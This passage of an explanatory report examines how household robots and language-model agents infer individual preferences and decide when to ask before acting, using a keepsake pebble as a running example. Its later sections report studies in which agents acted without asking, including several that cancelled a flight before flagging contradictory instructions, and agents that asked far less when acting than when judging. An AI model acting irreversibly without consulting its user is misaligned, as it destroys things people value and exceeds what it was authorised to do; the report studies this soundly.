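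The researchers tested this on 96 written scenarios, each with 4 to 10 example placements and the same number of new objects.

| What the language model had to go on | New objects placed correctly |
|---|---|
| No examples, only common sense | 45.6% |
| The examples, without summarising them | 78.5% |
| Its own summary of the examples | 91.2% |
| A summary written by a person | 97.5% |

The model did poorly with common sense alone because several places were reasonable and only the examples showed which one the owner used. It did much better when it wrote down the owner's rule before choosing places. When it chose places directly from the examples, they were usually sensible but often didn't fit the owner's system.

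A real robot then tidied objects off the floor in eight scenarios and put 85.0 per cent of them in the right place. It found 92.5 per cent of the objects using overhead cameras. Of those, it recognised the category of 95.5 per cent and successfully moved 96.2 per cent. Multiplying these three figures gives 85.0 per cent, so all the errors came from vision and handling. The language model always picked the right place when given the category.

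This result is impressive given how little the owner has to do. But according to Ramachandruni and Chernova, the benchmark's preferences came from predefined rules, such as putting shirts on the sofa and other clothes in the closet, so a method that looks for rules should do well on it.

### What happened with real people's shelves

Ramachandruni and Chernova built a harder test, called PARSEC, from the choices of 72 people. Each person arranged six sets of objects online, all in the same pantry, bathroom cabinet, dresser, fridge or display shelf. The researchers then removed some objects from an arrangement and asked each system to put them back, using that person's other arrangements, the objects still in place, or both.

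| System | Evidence it uses | Objects placed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM (the researchers' own) | Earlier arrangements and objects still in place | 59% |
| APRICOT, without its questions to the user | Earlier arrangements and objects still in place | 53% |
| TidyBot, given one earlier arrangement at random | Earlier arrangement | 44% |
| ConSOR | Objects still in place | 37% |
| Collaborative filtering | Earlier arrangements | 28% |
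| NeatNet | Earlier arrangements | 28% |

The top three systems use GPT-4 and needed no training on this data. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, since Abdo's original table contained over a thousand people. Ramachandruni and Chernova attribute NeatNet's low score to a shortage of data for each piece of furniture, though they think collaborative filtering is also limited by considering only two objects at a time.

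TidyBot's fall from 91 to 44 per cent is more surprising. The two tests differ in many ways, but the fall is probably partly because people are less consistent than rules. In one comparison, real people's fridge arrangements varied more from one occasion to the next than those of two invented users who followed fixed rules. The paper gives the example of a person who puts the peanut butter on different shelves at different times, but mainly wants it near the bread. TidyBot saw only one of these arrangements, so it could mistake a chance placement for a preference.

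ContextSortLM first writes rules for each earlier arrangement. It then merges them into a single list that can give an object several acceptable places, and uses that list and what is already on the shelves to place objects. Its 59 per cent score may understate an owner's satisfaction. When 108 online raters compared the systems' arrangements with a person's earlier ones, they accepted most variations in where things went. They objected mainly when an unrelated item took up a special-purpose spot, such as the vegetable drawer. Putting the peanut butter on the wrong shelf is usually a small mistake that the owner can fix by moving it back.

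*LLM-Personalize* (Han, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) trains the language model itself to suit a household. The model plans how to tidy several rooms, using a map of objects that it updates as the robot explores. It first learns to imitate example plans, then trains on its own better attempts. In Housekeep, the simulation based on crowdworkers' views of where kinds of object belong, it achieved a success rate more than 30 per cent higher than existing language-model planners. But retraining a model requires more data and computation than typing in a few examples.

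### Watching and talking

More recently, researchers have tried to infer preferences the owner hasn't stated. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues give a model three recordings of a simulated person doing housework, followed by a vague request in a different room, such as "prepare an apple". The recordings might show that this person always washes fruit before cutting it. Their benchmark covers 290 preferences about how to handle objects, where to put them and what order to do things in.

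The researchers measured how often models identified the right preference with and without the recordings. Some models received video, while others received an error-free written log of the same actions.

| Model and type of preference | With recordings | Without recordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with written logs: places and ways of handling things | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 with written logs: order of tasks | 78% | 19% |
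| Gemini 3.1 Pro with video: places and ways of handling things | 63% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with video: order of tasks | 52% | 14% |

GPT-5.5 could guess 82 per cent of the preferences about places and handling without any evidence about the person. Many of those preferences must therefore be close to common sense, even though the benchmark is about differences between people. The order of tasks is harder to guess, and the recordings helped much more with it. Learning preferences from video was also much harder than learning them from a perfect log, which no real robot would have.

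Xu and colleagues also counted how many steps of a plan would have to change to match the correct one. For preferences about places and handling, where a correct plan has about 16 steps, GPT-5.5's plans needed 6.1 changes when it planned directly from the logs, 2.4 when it first put the preference into words, and 0.1 when the researchers gave it the preference. So for these preferences, nearly all the errors came from failing to work out what the person wanted. Preferences about the order of tasks were harder to carry out. A correct plan for these has about 36 steps, and GPT-5.5's plans needed 21.9 changes when it planned directly from the logs and still needed 9.8 when the researchers gave it the preference.

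A simpler method is to ask the user. *CLIPR*, the method in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), has a language model interview the user in a limited number of messages. The model is given examples of the tasks the robot will face and instructed to learn every relevant preference, including tastes in food, drinks and brands and how they depend on who is present or the time of day. It then turns the conversation into a numbered list of rules meant to be specific enough for the robot to act on, such as "Always serve drinks cold, never hot".

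A physical robot can know what someone wants and still fail to do it. In one part of *RobotAgentBench*, the robot is told, for example, the user's tastes or the rules for sorting waste, and only has to touch the right drink, snack, piece of waste or item on the sofa. Systems that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements touched the right one between 2 and 25 per cent of the time. Agents that wrote their own control code did better, succeeding 38 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra, 60 per cent with Claude Opus 5.5 and 80 per cent with Gemini 4 Argon. None of the agents tested on a full tidy-up scored above 21 per cent, mainly because they kept getting stuck on individual actions. Xu's models only had to write a plan, which helps explain why GPT-5.5 made almost no errors about places and handling once it had the right preference.

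### A keepsake is an exception to its kind

Suppose the owner of the pebble often tracks stones in on her boots. She shows her robot three of them and asks it to put them back in the garden. The robot concludes that stones go outside, which is right for ordinary stones, but it then carries her mother's pebble out to the flower bed. Its rule fits everything she has shown it, and more examples of ordinary stones would only make the robot more confident.

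All of these systems learn mainly about kinds of objects or tasks, which lets them deal with a sock they have never seen before. But a keepsake matters because of how it differs from other things of its kind.

In Hönekopp's terms, the owner's attachment is private taste. Collaborative filtering can predict private taste only where it follows a pattern found in other people, such as keeping tea near sugar. Ana's 3 extra points for her pebble, in the earlier table of invented scores, don't follow such a pattern. If nobody else has rated a pair containing this pebble, the method has no ratings to use. Abdo and colleagues handle new objects by finding similar ones in the product categories of online shops. This worked for most groceries but failed for bread and candy, because the method found no similar items that people had rated. The closest match for the pebble might be decorative gravel,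 and the robot couldn't learn about the pebble's connection to her mother from a preference about gravel.

TidyBot has a similar problem with recognising objects. After the language model has written its rule, an image classifier called CLIP assigns each object to one of the rule's categories. CLIP was right 95.5 per cent of the time when choosing from these few categories, but only 52.3 per cent of the time when choosing from the names of all the objects in the tests. The short list therefore helps with tidying, but CLIP always chooses a category, so if the only options are toys, clothes and cans, it has to label the pebble as one of them. TidyBot can also learn from examples which things to drop into a box from just above it and which to toss in. A rule to toss toys would be fine for a plush rabbit but could break a china one that had belonged to the owner's grandmother.

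Wu and colleagues report that their most common problem with summaries was that the model listed the example objects instead of finding a category. They rightly count this as a failure, since a list doesn't help the robot with new objects. For a keepsake, though, the robot needs an entry that applies only to that object. Ramachandruni and Chernova plan to make ContextSortLM ignore outlying placements, such as a coffee mug left in the fridge. Ignoring the mug would probably improve the score, but a pebble among the spice jars is also an outlier, and ignoring it would discard the only evidence that somebody chose to put it there.

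PARSEC includes a person who keeps mementos on the left-hand shelf. A robot could learn that habit and follow it for anything it recognises as a memento. But the dataset labels objects by category, so a treasured pebble would get the same label as one from the driveway.

Xu and colleagues recommend stating preferences in words because a rule such as "wash fruit before cutting it" leaves out the lighting, the room and the particular apple. This seems to help models apply a preference in a new room. But in the pebble's case, the preference depends on the particular object.

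### How much can similar people reveal?

A robot can reasonably learn about a new owner from other people, because some people keep very little and others keep a great deal. A new owner who saves ticket stubs, dried flowers and birthday cards is probably more likely than average to treasure an odd pebble. Collaborative filtering could discover this pattern if researchers asked people which things they would mind losing instead of which groceries belong together.

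Suppose that one owner in 200 treasures a pebble on her table, as in the earlier example, but among people who save ticket stubs, the figure is one in 20. Learning that this owner saves stubs would raise the robot's estimate of the chance that she treasures a pebble from 0.5 to 5 per cent. That is a big improvement, but this information about similar people raises the estimate for every pebble in her home by the same amount. If she has one from her mother's garden and nineteen in a plant pot, the robot still can't tell which one she would miss.

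A designer could also sort users into groups and learn one reward function for each group. This avoids building a model for every person, and it protects minority preferences better than pooled training does, as long as enough people share the preference to form a group. People who want their tea near their sugar could easily form one, but nobody else shares this owner's attachment to this pebble, so she would be grouped with people who would throw it away.

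The tests in this section count correct placements, correct steps or completed tasks, and none gives extra weight to an object that its owner could never replace. Suppose a robot tidies 200 objects, puts 199 where the owner wants them and throws out the pebble, which the owner could never replace. Its placement accuracy is 99.5 per cent. A second robot that keeps the pebble but puts ten mugs on the wrong shelf scores 95 per cent, though most owners would surely prefer it.

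### Would it help to remember individual objects?

The obvious solution is to add a memory. An owner says, "This pebble was my mother's. Please leave it on the table," and the robot stores the sentence with a picture and a location. The entry for this pebble then overrides any rule about stones. Nothing in the systems above prevents this, and a language model can easily handle both a general rule and an exception. Researchers are already interested in knowledge about individual objects. For example, Hu and colleagues' EgoAsk teaches robots facts such as whose cup is whose.

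This would solve a large part of the problem. One sentence could protect the pebble for years, and the owner wouldn't need to turn her feelings into a rule. The robot would still have to recognise the same pebble after someone moves it to the windowsill next to two others, and find the right entry before it starts clearing up. Xu and colleagues give their models the relevant recordings, but they acknowledge that a real agent would have to search a long memory for them. These are engineering problems, though, and there is no obvious reason to think they can't be solved.

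But somebody has to tell the robot about the pebble first. Xu and colleagues cite several recent systems that remember things about their users, and note that this work concerns how an agent stores and retrieves information. Their own results suggest that obtaining the information is harder. The memory starts out empty, and an owner may not think of the pebble until she notices it is gone.

An interview could fill some of the memory on the first day, but whether the pebble comes up depends on the questions. CLIPR's interviewer concentrates on the tasks the robot will face, so the objects on a shelf might never come up in a conversation about serving drinks. Even an owner asked directly about treasured belongings might forget a few.

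The robot should therefore be careful about what it infers from her silence. Take the earlier 3 per cent prior for a pebble on an open shelf. If an owner who treasured it would mention it in 70 per cent of interviews, and someone who didn't care would never mention it, the chance that an unmentioned pebble is a keepsake is

(0.03 × 0.3) / (0.03 × 0.3 + 0.97) ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9 per cent. If the interview was mostly about drinks and she would have mentioned the pebble only 10 per cent of the time, the chance is still about 2.7 per cent, so the interview has taught the robot almost nothing about it. CLIPR asks its language model for rules that capture all of the user's preferences. A robot that believed its list really was complete would put the chance at zero in both cases, and would treat the pebble less carefully than a robot that had never interviewed anyone.

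A robot could partly fill the memory without being told anything. If it lives with the owner, it might see her lift the pebble, wipe the shelf and put the pebble back. This is better evidence than a single look at the room, because the robot no longer has to guess how often somebody has tidied around the pebble. But the robot has to watch for this kind of behaviour and record which object was involved, whereas the systems in this section mostly condense what they see into habits. And if the owner hires a robot because she never gets round to dusting, she may never give it anything to watch.

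## When should an agent ask, and when should it leave things alone?

A robot with an empty memory could ask its owner before touching anything, but if she has to answer a question about every used tissue, she might as well clear the table herself. A designer therefore needs a rule for when a question is worth the interruption.

Suppose the robot finds an object it could throw away. Let *p* be the chance that the owner would mind, *L* her loss if the robot discards something she treasures, *b* the gain from clearing away something she doesn't want, and *q* the cost to her of answering a question. The robot can discard the object, leave it, or ask and do as she says. On average, these options are worth

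discard: (1 − *p*)*b* − *pL*

leave: 0

ask: (1 − *p*)*b* − *q*

Discarding and asking both bring the gain *b* when the owner doesn't want the object. But discarding risks the loss *L*, while asking brings a loss of *q* every time. So asking is better than discarding when *pL* is greater than *q*, and better than leaving the object alone when (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *q*.

### A plate, a ticket stub and a tissue

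In the invented cases below, clearing away an unwanted object is worth 1 and a question costs 0.2.

| Object | *p* | *L* | Discard | Leave | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner plate | 0.99 | 20 | −19.79 | 0 | −0.19 | Leave |
| Ticket stub | 0.03 | 100 | −2.03 | 0 | 0.77 | Ask |
| Used tissue | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.80 | Discard |

Leaving the plate alone means not throwing it out, so the robot can still carry it to the kitchen. The robot has no reason to ask about the plate, because almost nobody would want it in the bin. It shouldn't ask about the tissue either, because the expected harm from discarding a treasured one is only 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01.

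The stub is worth asking about, even though 97 owners in 100 will tell the robot to throw it away. The benefit of asking depends on what the robot would otherwise do. A careless robot, such as one that follows the majority view from pooled training, would discard the stub, so asking avoids an average loss of 3. A cautious robot would leave the stub on the shelf forever, and by asking it usually gets permission to throw the stub away.

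With a loss of 100, asking is the best choice for any *p* between 0.2 and 80 per cent. With a loss of 1, the range narrows to 20 to 80 per cent. So it makes sense to ask about an uncommon preference only if violating it would do a lot of harm. The agent should also ask about the pebble that one owner in 200 would miss, with a loss of 200, because asking has a value of about 0.80 and discarding it has a value slightly below zero.

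The robot should use its latest estimate of *p*, which may differ a lot from the prevalence it started with. After the pebble in the earlier example survived twenty tidyings, the estimate rose to 69 per cent. At that estimate, asking is worth only 0.11 more than leaving the pebble alone. Once the estimate passes 80 per cent, the robot should leave the pebble alone without asking.

### Why a confident robot may still need to ask

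In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) used similar reasoning for LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the chance that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate and the benefits and drawbacks of each option, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in its best guess.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a general version for agents built on language models:

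value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

The agent asks only if this value exceeds the cost of asking. The value is 0.97 − 0 = 0.97 for the stub, but only 0.01 for the plate and the tissue. The same rule therefore explains why the robot should leave the plate and discard the tissue without asking.

Many systems instead ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold. A robot with a threshold of 90 per cent would throw out the stub without asking, because it can be 97 per cent sure that the owner doesn't want it. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to throw out the stub in the other 3 per cent of cases.

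Dong and colleagues compared the two approaches on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question. In a game that mixed guessing animals with diagnosing diseases, where a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, it scored 14.14 when the penalty was low, while the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. But the agent still has to estimate the probabilities, and a poor estimate of how many people treasure ticket stubs would lead to a poor decision.

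An agent may also ask a question to get permission. It may know everything relevant about a file and still need the owner's approval to delete it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) allows for this by treating a question as having no value as information if the answer would not change the agent's beliefs, what it has authority to do, or the value of its later actions.

### A box for doubtful objects

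The robot could also put the stub in a box for the owner to look through later. Suppose this is worth 0.9 if she doesn't want the stub, since it's out of sight but still in the house, and costs her 2 if she does, since she has to notice that it has gone and fetch it back. For the stub, the box is worth

0.97 × 0.9 − 0.03 × 2 ≈ 0.81

which is slightly more than the 0.77 for asking. The tissue should still go straight into the bin, because the box is worth only 0.90 for it and discarding is worth 0.99.

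Putting the stub in the box is better than asking only if the owner, when she goes through the box, would miss a treasured stub less than about 1.5 per cent of the time. This assumes that any stub she misses is lost for good. The box is better than leaving the stub on the shelf as long as she would miss a treasured stub less than about 28 per cent of the time. A robot that never emptied the box without her approval would avoid the risk of permanent loss, but she would accumulate a lot of boxes.

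*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) makes a related comparison between asking first and acting with the option of correction afterwards. If a robot puts a mug on the wrong shelf, the owner can tell it to move the mug, so guessing is often less trouble than asking. Correction can't help once the rubbish lorry has taken the pebble, but using the box lets the owner correct the mistake.

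The trash folder lets an agent remove files in a way the user can reverse. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to clean up the generated files in a Downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is a reasonable way to do this. Deleting it permanently is harder to justify because the user can't get it back.

### How to choose a few questions

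The decisions so far have each concerned one object, but a real task may involve dozens of possible changes. The answer about one change can make a question about another unnecessary. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) worked out how a robot should choose which changes to ask about when it can ask about only a few.

They sort everything the robot could change into free, locked, and unknown features. The robot may change free features, such as its own location, but must never change locked ones. It doesn't know whether the owner minds changes to unknown features, so it treats them as locked until she says otherwise.

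In their main example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as possible, but it doesn't know whether it may dirty a carpet, move boxes or open doors. To find out which of these matter, it first plans as if the owner allowed everything. The fastest route crosses the carpet, so the carpet matters. It then plans again with the carpet off limits. The new route moves a box and opens a door, so that box and door matter too. The robot keeps replanning with different combinations of these things forbidden until nothing new appears. This adds a second box, but not a third box or another door. The best route would never touch those, whatever the owner allowed, so the robot doesn't need to ask about them.

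It then chooses its questions by their regret, meaning how much worse off it could be than if it had asked something else. Suppose a robot already has a slow route that changes nothing it is unsure about. Opening a door would save it 9 minutes, and crossing a rug would save 8. Crossing the rug and moving a box would save 10, but moving the box alone would save nothing. The robot may ask about only two of the door, the rug and the box.

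| It asks about | Worst case for this choice | Minutes saved | Minutes it could have saved | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug and box | She allows only the door | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Rug and door | She allows the rug and box | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Box and door | She allows the rug and box | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The agent should ask about the rug and the door, even though the fastest route uses the rug and the box. If it asks those two questions, its route will never be more than 2 minutes slower than it would have been with the best pair of questions.

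If the robot judged its questions by their worst outcome rather than by regret, it would have no reason to prefer one question to another, because the owner might refuse everything. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, compared the two standards in an earlier setting and found that plans chosen to limit regret came much closer to the best possible plan than those chosen by worst outcome.

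Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 1,500 small grids, each with ten randomly placed carpets that the robot might or might not be allowed to dirty. The method always found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and did so much faster. A greedy method that built its list of questions step by step did well when the robot could ask about only one or two carpets, but fell behind as the number grew. The gap was widest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten mattered to its route. When it could ask about nearly all the carpets, even random questions worked well.

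The method is safe because the robot never changes an unknown feature without permission. If the robot chooses its questions badly, it wastes time but doesn't damage the carpet. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, covers cases where the robot starts without any safe route. The robot then tries to find a safe route, or prove that none exists, using as few questions as possible on average.

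However, the method has no prior, so in a home it would treat a plate, a stub and a tissue as equally unknown unless someone had already sorted them. A designer could use information about shared preferences to put breaking plates on the locked list and binning tissues on the free list, which would leave the robot's few questions for stubs and pebbles. But the robot can ask about the pebble only if it is on one of the lists, so a robot that models the table as "one plate and some clutter" can't ask about it.

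### Asking when several actions seem plausible

KnowNo, a system from Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, handles instructions that a robot could reasonably carry out in more than one way. If someone asks it to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, it should ask which. The designer chooses an acceptable error rate ε, and KnowNo works as follows:

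1. A language model lists four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a score between 0 and 1.
3. The system removes every option whose score is below a cut-off.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks a person to choose.

The cut-off comes from a set of practice cases, usually 400, for which people have supplied the correct answer. If the designer accepts errors in 15 per cent of cases, the system sets the cut-off so that the model's scores for about 85 per cent of the correct answers are above it. If the cut-off is 0.2 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both are above it, so the robot asks. A poor model will often give correct answers low scores, which lowers the cut-off and leads to more questions. The error rate therefore stays within the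 accepted limit even when the model's confidence is unreliable, provided that the new cases resemble the practice ones, the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out what it plans.

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted three toy food items for a simulated person who liked healthy food, with information about only some of the person's preferences. In another, a mobile robot worked in an office kitchen. The researchers compared KnowNo with a method that ranks the options by score and adds them in order until their combined score passes a threshold. They tuned this method so that its plans were correct as often as KnowNo's.

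| Test and method | Tasks completed correctly | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting food, comparison method | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting food, never asks | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen, KnowNo | 76% | 67% |
| Office kitchen, comparison method | 75% | 81% |
| Office kitchen, never asks | 51% | 0% |

(The kitchen robot's plans were right 87 per cent of the time, just above the 85 per cent target, but it sometimes failed to carry them out.)

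Asking helped a great deal, and KnowNo got about the same result with fewer questions. It still asked at least one question in 92 per cent of the food-sorting trials. The researchers had deliberately filled these tests with ambiguous instructions, so it might ask fewer questions on an ordinary day at home.

KnowNo is less suited to keepsakes, because it counts every mistake equally. If the language model gives "discard the stub" a score of 0.97 and "leave the stub" 0.03, a cut-off of 0.2 removes the second option and the robot throws the stub away without asking. The guarantee would still hold, since discarding is right for 97 owners in 100. A designer could choose a much lower error rate, but the robot would then ask about many harmless ambiguities too. KnowNo works best when several actions are about equally likely to be right, but the robot should ask about the stub because a mistake,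 though unlikely, would be so serious.

### Do current agents ask when they should?

An agent may have a good rule for when to ask and still not follow it. Several studies from 2026 suggest that language models recognise uncertainty more reliably than they act on it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can often tell that a query is ambiguous when asked to judge it, but rarely mention the ambiguity or ask about it when they have to answer the same query.

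Pochampally found a similar gap with agents. He showed ten models 48 scenarios and asked whether an agent should go ahead with a proposed action, ask first or refuse. He then gave the models the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. They could always ask the user a question, but every model chose to ask less often when acting than when judging. The rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent. The two settings differed in several ways, such as whether the model saw a proposed action, so we can't tell what caused the drop. Still, a model that gives cautious answers on a questionnaire may be less cautious when it works with someone's files.

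In the judging test, making an action irreversible reduced how often models went ahead by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. However, 13 of the 24 pairs of scenarios that tested these two factors also differed in some other way.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. It tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act in one version and refuse or ask in the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5 per cent of pairs. On average, models held back correctly in 58.5 per cent of tasks that involved changing something and 61.8 per cent of tasks that only involved reporting, so they were no more careful when they could do damage. In one task, seven models acted too early, like a robot that empties the bin before asking about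 the pebble. They cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Pochampally compared reversible and irreversible versions of the same action, while Liu and colleagues compared different kinds of task, and many changes are easy to undo. Liu and colleagues also measured what agents did, whereas Pochampally's reversibility figures come from what models said an agent should do.

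Newer models still miss many chances to ask. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users gave computer-using agents requests that omitted some requirements. On the information tasks, where most of the omissions occurred, GPT-6 Astra asked a question 23.0 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 11.8 per cent. No other model asked more than 5 per cent of the time. Of all the models' questions, only 24 per cent were about something the user had left out, while 53 per cent were about something the user had already said. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed 62 simulated science tasks when the instructions were incomplete or conflicting, though it had completed the same tasks with full instructions. It could have asked questions, but in 59 of the 62 tasks it asked none.

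Getting answers may also help agents finish the job more than it prevents side effects. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that getting the requested information would raise completion rates by about 15 percentage points when the goal was unclear and 8 points when the context was unclear. It estimates that the same information would do little to reduce violations of constraints, which are closer to what this report calls side effects. These estimates depend on what the agents chose to ask about.

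It isn't always clear when an agent should have asked, either. The three computer science students who supplied Pochampally's reference answers all agreed on only 79 of the 156 scenarios. They may have disagreed partly because some mind interruptions more than others. If so, the penalty for asking a question, *q*, is partly a personal preference too, and the robot has to learn it for each owner.

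### The objects a robot has no reason to ask about

The asking rule depends on the robot's estimates of *p* and *L*. For the stub, these estimates can be fairly rough. With a loss of 100, the robot will ask if it estimates *p* at above 0.2 per cent, so it could underestimate the true 3 per cent by a factor of almost 15 and still ask. But if its camera labels the stub "paper scrap", or it has no information that people keep such things, it will treat the stub like a tissue.

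Having the owner list her treasured belongings in advance would only partly solve this, since she would have to remember the pebble, just as she would in an interview. Zhang and colleagues observe that users often lack the time, patience or foresight to specify everything an agent may change, though they don't measure this. The owner would probably recognise the pebble if the robot held it up, so asking about a particular object just before discarding it should work better than asking for a list. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), which tests whether agents seek out the facts that matter to a decision, also requires specific questions. The person who has the missing facts answers only questions about a specific object, so an agent can't rely on asking whether there is anything it should know.

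Asking about every object would be exhausting, and Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that feedback requiring constant oversight can overload people. They don't give figures, but the asking rule gives a rough idea of how much fatigue matters. Suppose a tired owner agrees to bin one treasured stub in ten without looking. The value of asking then falls from 0.77 to 0.47. If she does this for more than about a quarter of her treasured stubs, the robot would do better to leave every stub alone.

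Grouping questions is one remedy. Suppose the robot lays out 12 objects like the stub and asks whether the owner wants to keep any of them, and asking this single question reduces the total value by 0.5. If she answers correctly, the expected value is 12 × 0.97 − 0.5 = 11.14, compared with 12 × 0.77 = 9.24 for 12 separate questions. There is also about a 31 per cent chance that she treasures at least one of the objects, so the question will seem less pointless to her than one about a single stub. But people skim long lists. If she overlooks more than about 5 per cent of the things she treasures, separate questions are better, assuming she answers those carefully.

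Zhang and colleagues suggest another kind of grouping, in which the robot can ask about just one box if the owner feels the same about all the boxes in a room. This doesn't work for keepsakes, because the owner feels differently about them than about other objects of the same kind, so a question about several keepsakes has to show her each one.

An agent can also ask fewer questions if it asks better ones. In *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025), a robot asks how the situation changes the importance of something, such as whether its distance from the stove still matters when the stove is off. In simulations, it then needed about a tenth as many questions about the user's preferences to reach the same accuracy, though in one of the main tests it had already asked 100 questions about context. The method works by applying each answer to many situations, so it wouldn't help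 with a single keepsake.

The robot can also save its questions for actions it can't undo, much as Lindner and colleagues proposed with impact penalties. This lets it choose a good time to speak, so it could move the pebble to a tray and mention it that evening. Horvitz likewise recommended that agents consider deferring an action until it would be less distracting. Zhang and colleagues include changes that the robot may make as long as it reverses them, such as opening a door and closing it on the way out. When their robot could easily close the door, asking about the carpet was better than asking about leaving the door open.

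Current models may be able to follow such a policy if someone states it explicitly. When Pochampally tested three models on cases where a written rule determined whether to act or ask, they chose correctly between 97.3 and 100 per cent of the time. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked in 78 per cent of action tasks when the user had requested a chance to review first, compared with 16 per cent when the user had told them to act. A designer could therefore write a rule such as "never destroy or throw away anything without approval unless it is food waste or packaging". Such a rule is much easier to write than a list of everything an owner might treasure, because a household robot has only a few ways of getting rid of things permanently.

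A rule like this would protect the pebble even if the robot had no reason to think anyone cared about it. The exceptions would still need care, since some people keep chocolate wrappers from a first date. The rule also applies only to things the robot knows it is throwing away, so it wouldn't protect a small pebble that the robot vacuumed up with the dust under the sofa.

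## Which kind of ignorance causes more harm?

None of the researchers discussed so far has measured whether agents do more harm through ignorance of what nearly everyone wants or of what one person wants. Measuring this would require counting people's losses, including unreported ones, and establishing the reason for each. Without that count, we can still break harm into its parts and look at the evidence on each.

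### What makes up the harm

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties, including how often they occur, how severe they are and whether anyone can reverse them. Together with the chance that the agent does the wrong thing, these give

harm per year = times the situation arises × chance of a violation × average loss

The average loss depends on how much of the damage people can undo. If a family can restore its deleted photographs from a backup, the deletion causes only an afternoon's work and some worry.

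Suppose a company has robots in a thousand homes. Each robot carries ten plates a day. Over a year, it also finds 20 odds and ends, such as pebbles and ticket stubs, and throws them all away. The owners treasure 3 per cent of these objects. A broken plate counts as a loss of 1 and a treasured object as a loss of 100. All these numbers are invented.

| Situation | Times a year | Chance of harm | Loss each time | Total harm |
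|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plates, when the robot gives no weight to keeping them whole | 3,650,000 | 1% | 1 | 36,500 |
| Plates, when the robot tries to keep them whole | 3,650,000 | 0.001% | 1 | About 37 |
| Odd objects | 20,000 | 3% | 100 | 60,000 |

Ignorance about plates leads to 36,500 broken plates, while ignorance about keepsakes leads to only 600 destroyed objects. The lost keepsakes are still the greater harm if each counts as much as 100 plates, but not if each counts as much as 50. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how much people mind rare losses, which the surveys described earlier didn't measure.

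Even a robot that tries not to break plates breaks about 37 a year by accident. This kind of harm doesn't come from ignorance of what the owner wants, and it mattered a great deal in the incidents of 2026.

### Why gaps about everyone might be worse

Near-universal preferences cover the things whose loss harms people most, such as their health and their homes. A robot that leaves a pan on the heat can burn down a house, which does far more harm than misplacing a keepsake.

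A gap of this kind also repeats wherever the software runs, unlike a gap in what a robot knows about one owner. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a self-driving car that doesn't slow down for puddles because its model accounts for travel time but not for splashing pedestrians. Every car with that model would do the same at every puddle. Similarly, if a household robot leaves the tap running after one kitchen job in 10,000, a million such robots doing ten jobs a day each would leave 1,000 taps running every day.

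But harm that affects everyone is also easy to notice. The company would hear about the taps within days, and one update could correct every robot. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that developers generally test for catastrophic failures before release. A severe gap in an agent's knowledge of a shared preference may therefore do a lot of damage each day but not last long.

It would last longer if the model had the information but didn't use it, as often happened in Zhao and colleagues' tests of social norms. If that counts as ignorance, near-universal preferences still account for much of the ignorance.

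### Why gaps about one person might be worse

Small risks add up when a robot takes them often. Suppose it clears 100 odd objects from someone's loft, and the chance that the owner treasures any particular one is 3 per cent. If the objects are independent, the chance that the robot destroys at least one treasured thing is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Even if the robot makes the most likely guess about every object, the chance that it has guessed wrong at least once passes 50 per cent at the 23rd object. If owners treasure only one such object in 200, the chance still reaches 39 per cent by the hundredth.

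Independence is a strong assumption, because some people treasure far more of their things than others do. Suppose 30 per cent of owners treasure a tenth of their odd objects and the other 70 per cent treasure none. The average is still 3 per cent, but the chance that a randomly chosen owner loses something treasured falls from 95 to about 30 per cent. The expected number of losses per home is still three, but now 30 per cent of the owners lose about ten things each and the rest lose nothing.

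The developer might never find out, because an agent that threw away all 100 objects would score 100 per cent on a test that takes the majority's answer as correct, as MessySurfaces does. No update could fix the problem for everybody, since each owner treasures different things. Requiring the agent to ask first would help, but each owner would still have to answer the questions.

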